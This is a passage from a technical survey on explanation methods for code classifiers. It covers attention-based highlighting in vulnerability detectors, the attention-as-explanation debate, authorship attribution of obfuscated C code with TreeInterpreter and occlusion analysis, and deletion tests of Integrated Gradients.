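The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to a token's old vector instead of replacing that vector. If two consecutive layers had the matrix from the example, the row for `n` would change from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.355, 0.225 and 0.420. The value for `n` rises mostly because the formula assumes that the old vector and the attention result count equally for every token in every layer.

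### LineVul

The standard example for code is *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022), a vulnerability detector built from CodeBERT. Fu and Tantithamthavorn trained it on C and C++ functions from a dataset of 188,636, with one label per function. The labels did not show which lines were at fault, so the detector's ranking of lines is a by-product of attention.

When LineVul flags a function, it scores each subword by summing its attention weights, adds up the scores in each line and sorts the lines from highest to lowest. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they summed the weights from all 12 layers. According to Pintore and colleagues, LineVul uses only the first layer, and a script for running the model also uses only that layer, looping over its 12 heads. Layers and heads were probably confused because the model has 12 layers and each layer has 12 heads. The script also sets the scores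 of the start and end markers to zero, so they don't add to any line's score.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn reasoned that the tokens that contribute most to a "vulnerable" prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. Their ranking placed known flaws higher than five gradient-based methods did. This is evidence that the ranking finds flaws, but it doesn't establish that the network relied on the highlighted lines.

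### AutoFocus, an early test

In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) had tested that assumption more directly. They collected 1,023 Java programs that implement ten sorting algorithms, and trained a network to recognise the algorithm. The network was right on 85% of about 200 test programs. They then deleted statements one at a time and compared each statement's attention score with the change in the network's confidence in the correct algorithm. Within a program, the correlation between the two averaged 0.65 (standard deviation 0.26), so it was strong in many programs and weak in some.

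The network was not a transformer. It turned each program into a graph based on its syntax tree and updated every node from its neighbours. Attention came only at the end, to average the nodes into one vector:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{h_i \cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{h_j \cdot a}}, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$ and $a$ is a trained vector. Each node has one weight, and the classifier uses $y$ directly. If attention weights reflect influence in any network, they should do so in one like this.

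Statement size may account for part of the correlation between a statement's attention score and the effect of deleting it. A statement's score was the sum of its child nodes' scores, and deleting a statement also deleted everything nested inside it. An outer loop would tend to have both a high score and a large effect even if attention were spread evenly. Bui and colleagues did not compare their scores with a plain count of nodes, the obvious control. They presented the evaluation as preliminary and listed a comparison with gradient-based measures as future work. The test suggests that attention is a reasonable guide to important statements in their network, but it provides little evidence about scores summed over the 12 heads in CodeBERT's first layer.

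### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion for English text. Most of its experiments used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and keeps a running summary at each word. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of the summaries. Jain and Wallace argued that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

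Attention weights did not consistently match gradients or the effect of removing single words. On film reviews, with a BiLSTM encoder, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the effect of removing single words was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to about 0.65 on both datasets. This is probably because a BiLSTM's summary at one word also contains information about the words around it, so the weight on a position does not apply to that word alone. Transformers have the same problem because they mix tokens in every layer.

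In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A different set of weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same output of 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second argument. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights at random or searched automatically for new ones, separately for each text. This bypassed the part of the network that normally computes the weights, so no trained network had produced the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity," meaning that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

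"Attention is not not Explanation" found that some of the tasks used in "Attention is not Explanation" barely needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, so different weights unsurprisingly make little difference there. On hospital records of diabetes patients, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

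In another experiment, they transferred the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the transferred weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained a second BiLSTM to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. With those weights, the simple network scored only 0.700 on film reviews. On anaemia records, however, it scored 0.932 with the second BiLSTM's weights and 0.931 with the first's.

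The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that trained attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task. A highlight must meet a stricter standard because it is meant to show which tokens produced one particular prediction. The weak correlations that both papers accept are evidence against using attention for this purpose. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs with a single attention step, so neither paper's numbers carry over directly to transformers.

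### Why a high weight need not mean influence

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, a study of vulnerability detectors from 2023, defends attention on the grounds that it is the main mechanism of a transformer and so can serve as a direct explanation. But the attention formula has two factors, $A$ and $V$, and a highlight based on attention weights leaves out the second. Here is the row for `n` again, with invented values:

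| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.10 | (1, 3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| `--` | 0.30 | (4, −1) | (1.2, −0.3) | 1.2 |
| `;` | 0.60 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 |

The weighted values add up to (1, 0). The semicolon has twice the weight of `--`, but its value is small and points the other way, so it slightly weakens the result that `--` mostly produces. The last column follows the definition by Cunningham and Cirone:

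$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ (after the layer's output matrix) and $o_i$ is the sum of all the weighted values. The contributions add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative.

The contribution still describes only one step. Because of the residual connection, the layer adds (1, 0) to the old vector of `n`. If that vector was (10, 0), it changes little, whatever the attention weights are. Later layers can then amplify the change, cancel it or leave it unused. Summing the weights over heads also counts every head equally, even if the output of some heads is close to zero.

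Some tokens attract attention regardless of the program's content. Softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to what the head detects. In trained models, much of the surplus weight goes to a token with little content, often the first one, called an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Cirone found heads where the first token had most of the weight but contributed very little. They argue that sinks still damp weak signals, because their value vectors point against those of other tokens. A dark highlight on a start marker doesn't show this damping effect.

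### Evidence from transformers

Cunningham and Cirone tested several ways of scoring tokens from attention on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Multiplying them by the size of the value vectors helped, and contribution weights, which also include direction, did best. They left attention sinks out of the main test because removing them does disproportionate damage. All the scores start from attention, so the test doesn't compare attention with gradients.

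*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a model responds when a user tells it not to say a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction had an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model said it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. A highlight made from these averages would look nearly the same whether or not the model complied. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which indicates where information can flow but not what the model does with it.

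Attention weights can still be useful as input to a learned score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) confirms that averaging over heads is unreliable. Its method removes parts of the input and uses the effects to learn a coefficient for each head. With these coefficients, attention performed as well as methods that need many removals for every new input. LineVul's plain sum is equivalent to giving every head the same coefficient.

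Another approach combines attention with gradients. Grad-SAM, which *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and sets negative gradients to zero:

$$\max\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}},\, 0\right) A_{ij}$$

A weight now counts only if raising it would raise the score of class $c$, so two candidate authors can get different highlights. This requires a backward pass, which removes much of attention's speed advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes raw attention as efficient but not always faithful, and such combinations as an improvement on it.

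### Punctuation and special tokens in code

Code models show the same pattern as language models. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, ran CodeBERT on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets and averaged the attention weights for each type of token. The start and end markers received the most attention. The start marker dominated in layers 2 to 4, and the end marker peaked in layers 5 to 7 as the start marker's share fell. When Saad and Sharma multiplied the weights by the size of the value vectors, both markers contributed less than identifiers did.

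They also took the token pairs with the strongest connections and checked how many had the same parent in the syntax tree. For the best head in the second layer, the share was 54.8% using attention weights alone and 83.4% using weights times value size. In a few layers, the weights alone scored slightly higher. This tests how closely CodeBERT's internals follow syntax. The model was not classifying anything, so the results don't show which tokens would decide a label.

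*Droid* (2025) presents classifiers that detect AI-generated code and examines them with both attention and gradients. Much of the attention went to punctuation such as colons, semicolons and arrows. The gradients pointed to long descriptive comments, consecutive empty lines and extra spaces. A developer who saw only the attention map might conclude that the classifier reacts to semicolons, while the gradients suggest that it reacts to commenting style.

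According to the paper, both kinds of result are noisy and may not be faithful, and the disagreement alone doesn't prove the attention scores wrong. By the later layers, the vector at a semicolon may hold a summary of the whole statement before it, so the network could be using the statement through that vector. The highlight would then show where the network picked up the information, but not which part of the statement it came from.

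## How highlighting exposed author clues in C code, and where it stopped

Horlboge and colleagues wanted to protect people who write anti-censorship software under a pseudonym. They altered C programs in several ways to hide who wrote them, but two classifiers still often identified the programmers correctly. Feature highlighting helped the researchers find the clues that had survived mild changes. They could not make sense of the highlighted code under heavy obfuscation, so they instead removed parts of the original programs and observed how the classification changed.

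### The programs and the classifiers

One dataset came from Google Code Jam, a programming competition. It has 240 files by 30 authors who all solved the same eight tasks, so their solutions differ mostly in style. The researchers trained the classifiers on solutions to seven tasks and tested whether they could identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. They repeated this with each task as the test task.

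The other dataset has 1,284 files from 391 GitHub repositories by 81 authors. The researchers kept only files of 50 to 5,000 lines in which one person had written at least 90% of the code, and they held back one repository per author for testing. Getting the projects to build took about a month of work. The strict selection makes the author labels more trustworthy but the files less typical of code on GitHub.

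Before training, the researchers expanded all macros, deleted comments and ran a formatter over every file, so no highlight in this study can fall on an indent or a comment.

The first classifier follows *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015). It is a random forest that uses lexical and syntactic features. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training files. The second classifier is mainly a recurrent neural network, which processes its input step by step and keeps a running summary of what it has processed. It uses only lexical features, so it has no direct access to the syntax tree.

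On unaltered competition code, the forest identified the author with an accuracy of 0.688 and the network with 0.754. On GitHub code, their accuracies were only 0.284 and 0.346. Errors in rebuilding the classifiers are unlikely to be the reason, because both came within half a percentage point of previously published results on an older C++ dataset. Horlboge and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the missing comments and layout, the smaller variety of C compared with C++, and the many different purposes of the GitHub projects.

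### Accuracy after altering the code

The researchers altered the code in four ways. They normalised it with their 13 rules, obfuscated it mildly with Stunnix, obfuscated it heavily with Tigress, and used a program that imitates other authors' styles until the classifier's prediction changes. They tested each alteration first on classifiers trained only on ordinary code, then on adaptive classifiers, which were trained on code altered in the same way as the test code.

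The 2022 version of the study by Horlboge and colleagues gives exact accuracies for the competition data:

| Code | Forest, ordinary training | Network, ordinary training | Forest, adaptive | Network, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.688 | 0.754 | – | – |
| Normalised | 0.204 | 0.146 | 0.533 | 0.529 |
| Imitated style | 0.117 | 0.050 | 0.688 | 0.563 |
| Stunnix | 0.371 | 0.392 | 0.625 | 0.504 |
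| Tigress | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.246 | 0.121 |

With ordinary training, both classifiers did no better than chance on code obfuscated with Tigress. They identified exactly one of the 30 authors correctly on every task. The simplest explanation is that each classifier assigned all the obfuscated files to a single author.

With adaptive training, however, the forest correctly attributed 59 of the 240 Tigress files and the network 29, while guessing would get about eight right. On GitHub code, adaptive classifiers reached up to 8% on Tigress files, against about 1% for guessing. The best result on each dataset is roughly seven times the chance level, so some trace of the author survives even virtualisation. For the other three alterations, accuracy on GitHub code stayed above 30%.

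The adaptive results for normalised and imitated code are inflated because the test set for each contained the original files as well as the altered ones. If the forest's accuracy on the originals was still 0.688, its accuracy on the normalised files was only about 0.38, which is still well above the 0.204 without adaptive training. For the two obfuscators, the researchers trained and tested on obfuscated files alone.

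*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an earlier deep-learning study that reported about 93% accuracy on obfuscated code, much higher than the 25% for Tigress. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "obfuscated" can mean anything from renamed variables to virtualisation, and the datasets differ.

Accuracy counts only the top-ranked name, but an investigator may well look further down the list, so Horlboge and colleagues also computed an uncertainty score. The score is 1 minus the range of the classifier's confidence values for the true author and the four other authors with the closest values. A score near 1 means that the classifier has almost the same confidence in all five. On unaltered competition code the forest scored 0.840 and the network 0.261, so the range averaged only 0.16 for the forest and 0.74 for the network. The forest often has little confidence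 for a highlight to explain, even when it ranks the right author first.

Accuracy also varied between authors. With adaptive training, the network identified some authors almost perfectly and others hardly at all, while the forest's scores varied less. A low average accuracy therefore doesn't show that Tigress protects any particular author.

No rewriting tool that preserves a program's behaviour can always remove every clue to its author. Horlboge and colleagues proved this by supposing that a tool could hide the author from every possible classifier. Such a tool would have to produce identical outputs for any two programs by different authors that behave identically, because someone could build a classifier to detect any difference. It would produce different outputs for programs that behave differently, because it preserves behaviour. Comparing outputs would then reveal whether any two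 programs behave the same, which no algorithm can decide in general. The proof puts no limit on how obscure the remaining difference may be, so it could easily be one that a person would never notice.

### TreeInterpreter

Gradient and attention methods don't work on a random forest. A forest has no attention weights, and its output changes in steps when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Horlboge and colleagues instead used TreeInterpreter, a Python library by Ando Saabas. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska et al., 2013) sets out the underlying calculation for classification forests.

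Each node of a decision tree holds some of the training files. Let $p_c(v)$ be the share of the files in node $v$ that belong to author $c$. When a new program moves from node $v$ to one of its children $w$, this share changes, and the method credits the change to the feature that the tree tested at $v$. With $T$ trees, the score of feature $f$ is

$$\mathrm{FC}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{\substack{v \to w \text{ in tree } t\\ v \text{ tests } f}} \big(p_c(w) - p_c(v)\big)$$

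where the inner sum covers only the steps on the program's own path.

Suppose a tree was trained on equal numbers of files by four authors, so author A starts with a share of 0.25. The tree first tests whether the program includes `string.h`, and because it does, A's share rises to 0.40. The program also calls `scanf` more than twice, which raises the share to 0.70, and declares two variables in one statement, which raises it to 1.00. The three features get scores equal to these increases, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30.

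These add up to 0.75, the full rise from 0.25 to 1.00. This is the same kind of completeness that Integrated Gradients has, but measured from the average training file instead of an artificial empty input. The method also gives separate scores for each author.

Like Integrated Gradients, the method can divide the total in questionable ways. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed this with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. The first predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 20. The tree tests for fever first, so the prediction for a patient with both symptoms moves from 20 to 40 and then to 80. Fever gets a score of 20 and the cough gets 40, even though both symptoms affect the prediction in the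 same way.

The second tree tests for cough first, and a cough adds another 10 to the risk whether or not the patient has fever. The path is now 25, 50, 90. The cough's score falls from 40 to 25, although the prediction depends on it more.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) traces the problem to the position of the tests. When several conditions must all hold, tests near the top of the tree get much less credit than tests near the bottom. In a forest, different trees apply the tests in different orders, which probably evens out some of the difference. But if most trees test the same strong clue first, its highlighting may be paler than it should be.

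Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found another weakness. He trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and included passenger ID numbers, which have nothing to do with survival. The IDs received sizable importance scores even after he shuffled them. Trees tend to split on features with many distinct values, such as token frequencies in source code, because these features offer many chances to fit noise in the training data.

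As with `play.google.com`, such a score can still be faithful, because the trees really did split on the ID number.

### From features back to code

TreeInterpreter scores features, so to colour the code, Horlboge and colleagues changed the feature extraction to also record where in the file each feature came from. For syntactic features, they took the positions from Clang, a compiler front end that builds the syntax tree. A few features, such as the depth of the tree, have no particular location and were left out of the highlighting, so the colours may not account for the whole prediction.

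A count of `int` has one score for the whole file, so highlighting can't show that one particular `int` mattered more than the others. A tree can also use the absence of something as evidence. If an author never writes `goto`, its absence may be evidence for that author, but highlighting can't show this because there is no `goto` in the file to colour.

### The published highlight

Horlboge and colleagues published an example showing part of a program obfuscated with Stunnix. The darker areas are the `#include` lines, variable declarations and calls to library functions such as `scanf`. The researchers report that these patterns recurred consistently for the same author.

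The highlight is useful because every dark area is still a construct a C programmer recognizes. Stunnix did not change the headers, the type `int` or the name `scanf`. The longer excerpt in the 2022 version still shows that the author included three headers and declared some variables in pairs and others singly.

A reader can describe such a highlight as a habit, such as including `string.h` or reading integers with `scanf`. An examiner can then look for the same habit in the author's other files and check how common it is among the other suspects. They can also question the evidence, because a row of headers may come from a template that the author pastes into every competition entry, and someone else could copy it.

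The 13 normalisation rules would split the paired declarations and remove that clue, but they don't change the includes, strings or library calls. A highlight on any of these is as readable as in the original, and the tidier code around it is easier to follow than Stunnix's output.

The random forest is also easier to interpret because people defined its features, such as keyword counts and tree patterns, in advance. Each feature therefore has a meaning before the forest gives it any weight, while the vectors a neural network learns may not. The published example explains the random forest, so it is not direct evidence about highlights for neural author classifiers. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) has since applied Integrated Gradients to such classifiers.

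It is also only one example. Horlboge and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the highlight, or whether the forest's prediction would have changed without the dark areas. The same patterns appear in the author's other files, which is encouraging, but a pattern can be typical of an author without having decided this prediction.

### Where highlighting stopped

Horlboge and colleagues could still highlight the files that Tigress produced, but they write that the highlighted areas are "incomprehensible by design" and that this impedes further analysis. In the 2022 version, they describe highlighting as effective for "normalized, imitated or mildly obfuscated code".

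This limit is a qualitative judgement by a few experts about their own material. The researchers published no highlight of a Tigress file and did not measure how much less a reader learns from one. Their judgement is plausible, because Tigress exists to stop people from understanding code, and most of what a highlight can mark is code that the tool generated. Still, someone with better tools or more time might have been able to use the highlights.

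The adaptive forest also attributed 181 of the 240 Tigress files, about three quarters, to the wrong author. For those files, even a readable highlight of the forest's answer would explain a mistake.

### Occlusion analysis

In occlusion analysis, researchers remove part of the original code, obfuscate the rest and measure how the prediction changes, so they don't have to read the obfuscated code. Horlboge and colleagues took the idea from image recognition, where researchers cover part of a picture to see whether the classifier still recognises the object.

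The procedure needs the original program, the obfuscator, the classifier and the name of the author whose score it should explain. It has four steps:

1. Obfuscate the whole program, classify the result and note the confidence in the author. Suppose it is 0.40.
2. Divide the original program into segments, for example single lines.
3. Create a list with one relevance score per segment, all set to zero.
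4. Take out one segment, obfuscate what remains and classify it again. If the confidence is now 0.15, the segment's relevance is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Put the segment back and go on to the next.

In symbols, let $Y$ be the obfuscator, $A_t$ the classifier's confidence in author $t$, and $p_s$ the program $p$ without segment $s$. The relevance of the segment is then

$$R_s = A_t\big(Y(p)\big) - A_t\big(Y(p_s)\big)$$

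For three lines of the number-adding program used earlier, the results might look like this (all values invented):

| Line removed | Confidence without it | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| `scanf("%d", &n);` | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| `printf("%d\n", sum);` | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| `while (n > 0)` | 0.43 | −0.03 |

The `scanf` line supports the attribution most. The `while` line has a negative score because the classifier is slightly more confident without it. An analyst can use these scores to colour the readable original source, even though the classifier processed only the obfuscated version.

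The `scanf` line may leave traces in several places in Tigress' output, and its relevance score covers all of them together. An analyst learns from the score that the line reveals the author, but not which characters in the output the classifier used. A highlight on the obfuscated file would mark those characters.

Occlusion needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works for both the forest and the network. However, it requires obfuscating and classifying the program again for every segment. A 200-line program has to be obfuscated and classified 201 times.

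The method also needs the original source code. Developers who want to know what might identify them have it, as do researchers, but a forensic examiner who has only an obfuscated malware sample cannot use the method in place of a readable highlight.

### Splitting by lines or by slices

Removing a line from a program often breaks it. Horlboge and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the segments.

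The first simply uses the lines of the text. In the number-adding program, an analyst can delete the `scanf` line and still have valid C, although `n` then has no defined value. Deleting the declaration `int n, sum = 0;` leaves two undeclared variables, and the obfuscator will probably reject the program. Other deletions are valid but have side effects:

```c
while (n > 0)
    sum += n--;
printf("%d\n", sum);
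```

Removing the loop's middle line makes the `printf` its new body, and the loop prints forever if `n` starts above zero. The classifier would then process a program with a different structure, so the relevance score would reflect that change as well as the missing line. Even so, the researchers found that the remaining code is often valid and that the method can narrow the search to particular lines.

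The second way uses backward program slicing, which starts from one point in a program and collects every statement that can affect it. The researchers used Frama-C, an analysis framework for C, which keeps the slices syntactically correct. They complained that the slices often become large.

In the small program, the value that `printf` prints depends on `sum`, which depends on the loop, which depends on `n`, which comes from `scanf`. The slice for the `printf` line is therefore the whole program, so a high relevance score for it would be correct but useless, because it would not single out any lines. Slices for different points can also overlap, so the same line may contribute to several scores.

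Line splitting is better at locating a clue, but slicing is less likely to break the program. When both methods identify the same few lines, the result is less likely to come from a syntax error or a changed loop.

### Redundant clues and random choices

Two further problems follow from the procedure itself, although nobody has measured how much they affected this study.

The first is redundancy, which also distorts tests that remove single tokens. Suppose a program calls `scanf` in two places, and either call is enough to identify the author. Removing either one lowers the confidence from 0.40 to 0.38, a relevance of 0.02, while removing both might lower it to 0.15. An analyst could test lines in pairs, but a 100-line program has 4,950 pairs. A low occlusion score is therefore weak evidence that a line doesn't help identify the author.

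The scores also don't have to add up to any particular total. In this example they sum to 0.04, while the two calls together account for 0.25 of the confidence.

The second problem is that Tigress makes random choices. Horlboge and colleagues gave the obfuscators random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices, so that each run produced different output. If an occlusion analysis does the same, two obfuscated versions differ because of both the missing line and the new random choices. If the confidence for the complete program varies between 0.33 and 0.46 from run to run, a drop of 0.05 after removing a line is very weak evidence that the line matters, though a drop of 0.25 is probably still meaningful.

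The code that Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues published as *On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* runs Tigress with a fixed seed unless the user asks for a random one. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but two versions of a program may still be obfuscated differently, because removing one line can reduce how many random numbers are needed and shift every later choice. The published procedure obfuscates each version once. Obfuscating each version with several seeds and comparing the average confidences would be safer.

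### Four groups of clues

Horlboge and colleagues used highlighting and occlusion on the competition data and inspected the marked regions by hand. They found four groups of clues that kept coming back:

| Clue | In normalised code | After Stunnix | After Tigress |
|---|---|---|---|
| String literals | unchanged | same characters in another notation | text gone, but its length affects the size of the code that rebuilds it |
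| Include directives | unchanged | unchanged | contents of the headers copied into the file |
| Library calls | unchanged | unchanged | most names gone, but number and types of arguments remain |
| Code structure | largely unchanged | unchanged | largely gone |

Stunnix changes the notation of a string in the same way every time, for example writing `%d` as `\x25\x64`. A person has to decode the new spelling to recognise the string, but a classifier can use it as a clue just as well as the original.

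Headers are an even clearer example. Tigress replaces a short `#include` line with everything the header contains, which is much harder to read but identifies the header just as well. A highlight in these declarations could be perfectly faithful, but few readers would recognize from it that the author includes `string.h`.

Library calls contain subtler clues. Even when Tigress hides a function's name, C still requires the types of its arguments. Types alone don't distinguish `abs` from `close`, since both take one `int` and return an `int`. But the header files name the argument `__x` for `abs` and `filedes` for `close`, and Tigress copies these names into the call, so a classifier can use them to tell the functions apart.

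All four groups come from competition code, where everyone solved the same tasks, so if only one author includes `string.h` for a task, this is probably habit. In a GitHub project, the headers depend much more on what the program does. A classifier trained on one author's networking project and another's graphics project could learn to tell the authors apart by recognising networking code. The highlight would still fall on an `#include` line and be just as readable, but it would mark the project's topic rather than the author's habit.

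### Removing the clues together

Horlboge and colleagues then reworked the obfuscation over several rounds so that strings, headers and library calls contained fewer clues to authorship. After each round, they checked what the explanation methods still found. Finally, they retrained both classifiers on the new files.

Accuracy on the competition data fell to 0.071 for the forest (17 of 240 files correct) and 0.058 for the network (14 files), down from 59 and 29 correct files with ordinary Tigress. The researchers call this close to guessing, although it is about twice the eight files guessing would get right. The uncertainty scores rose to 0.969 and 0.938, close to the level the researchers consider adequate protection for 30 authors.

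This is good evidence that the clues, taken together, mattered. The classifiers had the chance to learn from the new files and still lost most of their remaining accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the researchers had been wrong about all of the clues.

The result is much weaker evidence about any single clue or highlight. The researchers changed several things and reported one final accuracy per classifier, so one group of clues could have caused nearly all of the drop and another none of it. They had also found the clues by combining highlighting with occlusion, and the final accuracies don't show which method deserves the credit. Some of the changes made the files longer and more alike overall, which may have weakened clues that nobody had identified.

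The researchers could also consult the two classifiers after every round. They stress that a developer trying to stay anonymous normally doesn't know which classifier an investigator will use, and that the result holds only for this controlled setting. They did not report the same experiment for the GitHub data, where the effect might be quite different.

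## Deletion tests of whether highlighted tokens drive the prediction

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the tokens with the highest relevance scores, or keeps only those tokens, and classifies the code again. If the highlighting is faithful, removing these tokens should lower the classifier's confidence sharply, and keeping only them should preserve most of it. Occlusion analysis also removes code, but it uses the change in confidence to compute relevance scores, while a deletion test uses it to check scores that another method has already computed.

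In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran ran such a test on author classifiers. They fine-tuned seven language models pretrained on code, from CodeBERT (125 million parameters) to Code Llama (7 billion), to recognise authors. The data were about 12,000 snippets by 463 programmers from Google Code Jam, GitHub and LeetCode. Average accuracy was 96% on the five single-language datasets and 67% on the LeetCode data, which mix six languages and contain many short, similar solutions. They then scored the tokens with Integrated Gradients and tested the scores with two measures.

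### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $P(y_i \mid x_i)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted author $y_i$ for file $x_i$. Let $x_{R_i}$ be the file without its highest-scoring tokens, and $x_{A_i}$ the file with only those tokens. For $m$ test files,

$$\text{Necessity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\log P(y_i \mid x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_{R_i})\big)\right)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(y_i \mid x_{A_i})\right)$$

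For a single file, necessity is the original probability divided by the probability after the highlighted tokens are removed. If removing them lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, necessity is 3. A value of 1 means that the probability didn't change. Sufficiency is 1 divided by the probability when only the highlighted tokens are kept, so a probability of 0.8 gives 1.25. Despite the name, lower sufficiency is better. The ideal is 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 66 authors would score 66.

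Both measures average over files, which can hide failures. If the probability falls by a factor of 9 in one file and doesn't change in another, necessity is 3, the same as if it had fallen by a factor of 3 in both. Sufficiency also ignores the model's confidence on the full file. If a model gives its predicted author a probability of 0.5 on both the full file and the highlighted tokens, sufficiency is 2 even though the probability hasn't changed.

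Dipongkor and colleagues varied the share of tokens counted as highlighted. For most models, necessity was high and sufficiency kept falling until the share reached 30%. They concluded that Integrated Gradients finds the tokens that matter and used the top 30% in the rest of their analysis.

Part of this pattern would appear with any ranking of the tokens, because removing more tokens leaves less evidence and keeping more brings the file closer to the original. At 100%, every ranking gives the same result. The paper describes no comparison with removing a random 30% of the tokens, which makes its necessity scores hard to interpret. Suppose removing the highlighted tokens gives a necessity of 3. The highlighting is very informative if random removal gives 1.1, but nearly worthless if it gives 2.8.

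Thirty percent of the tokens is also a lot to read. In a 200-token file, that is 60 tokens, so the test could succeed even if only a dozen of them mattered.

### What the author classifiers relied on

Among snippets that a model correctly attributed to the same author, the top 30% of tokens overlapped by 84% to 94%. Dipongkor and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a consistent style for each author. But files by different authors also share many tokens, such as `int`, brackets and semicolons, so their top 30% might overlap a good deal too. The paper doesn't report the overlap between different authors. It shows their differences with word clouds, in which `int` is prominent for one author and the comment marker `//` for another. A highlighted `//` clearly points to a habit of writing comments, but comments are easy to remove.

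Different models relied on different tokens for the same author. The researchers attribute this to the models' tokenisers, the programs that split code into pieces. DeepSeek-Coder splits `addTwoNumbers` into `add`, `Two`, `Num` and `bers`, while Code Llama keeps `Numbers` whole. Tokenisers are probably only part of the reason, since the models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining.

The researchers also sorted tokens into 14 categories and averaged the relevance scores in each. The table lists these averages next to the results of a separate experiment, in which the researchers edited programs without changing their behavior and counted how often a model then predicted the wrong author.

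| Model | Parameters | Where relevance was highest | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | spread over most categories | 15.7% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | spread over most categories | 16.6% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | spread, including comments, operators and literals | 17.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | spread, including operators, types and punctuation | 17.9% |
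| UniXcoder | 223 million | identifiers and special tokens | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | special tokens and modifiers such as `static` | 28.7% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | keywords | 56.6% |

Special tokens here include the tokeniser's control tokens and the markers that join pieces of a word, none of which a programmer wrote. For UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder, colouring only the visible code may therefore leave out much of the attribution.

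The edits usefully complement deletion because they produce normal programs. GPT-4o made 28 kinds of edit, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops or removing comments. LeetCode's tests and a parser filtered out the failures, leaving 35,498 of 114,016 edited programs. Dipongkor and colleagues argue that models with widely spread relevance are harder to fool because an edit leaves some of the code they rely on unchanged. The table fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the median kind of edit affected 11 of the 14 categories. Code Llama was also at a disadvantage because the researchers could train only 0.24% as many parameters as the model contains. Comparing edits of equal size that do and don't affect the category a model relies on most would be more convincing.

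### Six methods on security classifiers

Earlier, Warnecke and colleagues had used deletion to compare highlighting methods. They removed the highest-scoring features step by step and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. In *VulDeePecker*, they replaced tokens with vectors of zeros. In the Android detector that takes raw bytecode, they replaced instructions with one that does nothing. They then computed the area under the curve of falling confidence, which is smaller when a method finds influential features early:

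| Method | *VulDeePecker* | Android bytecode detector |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.574 | 0.499 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.504 |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.919 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.983 |
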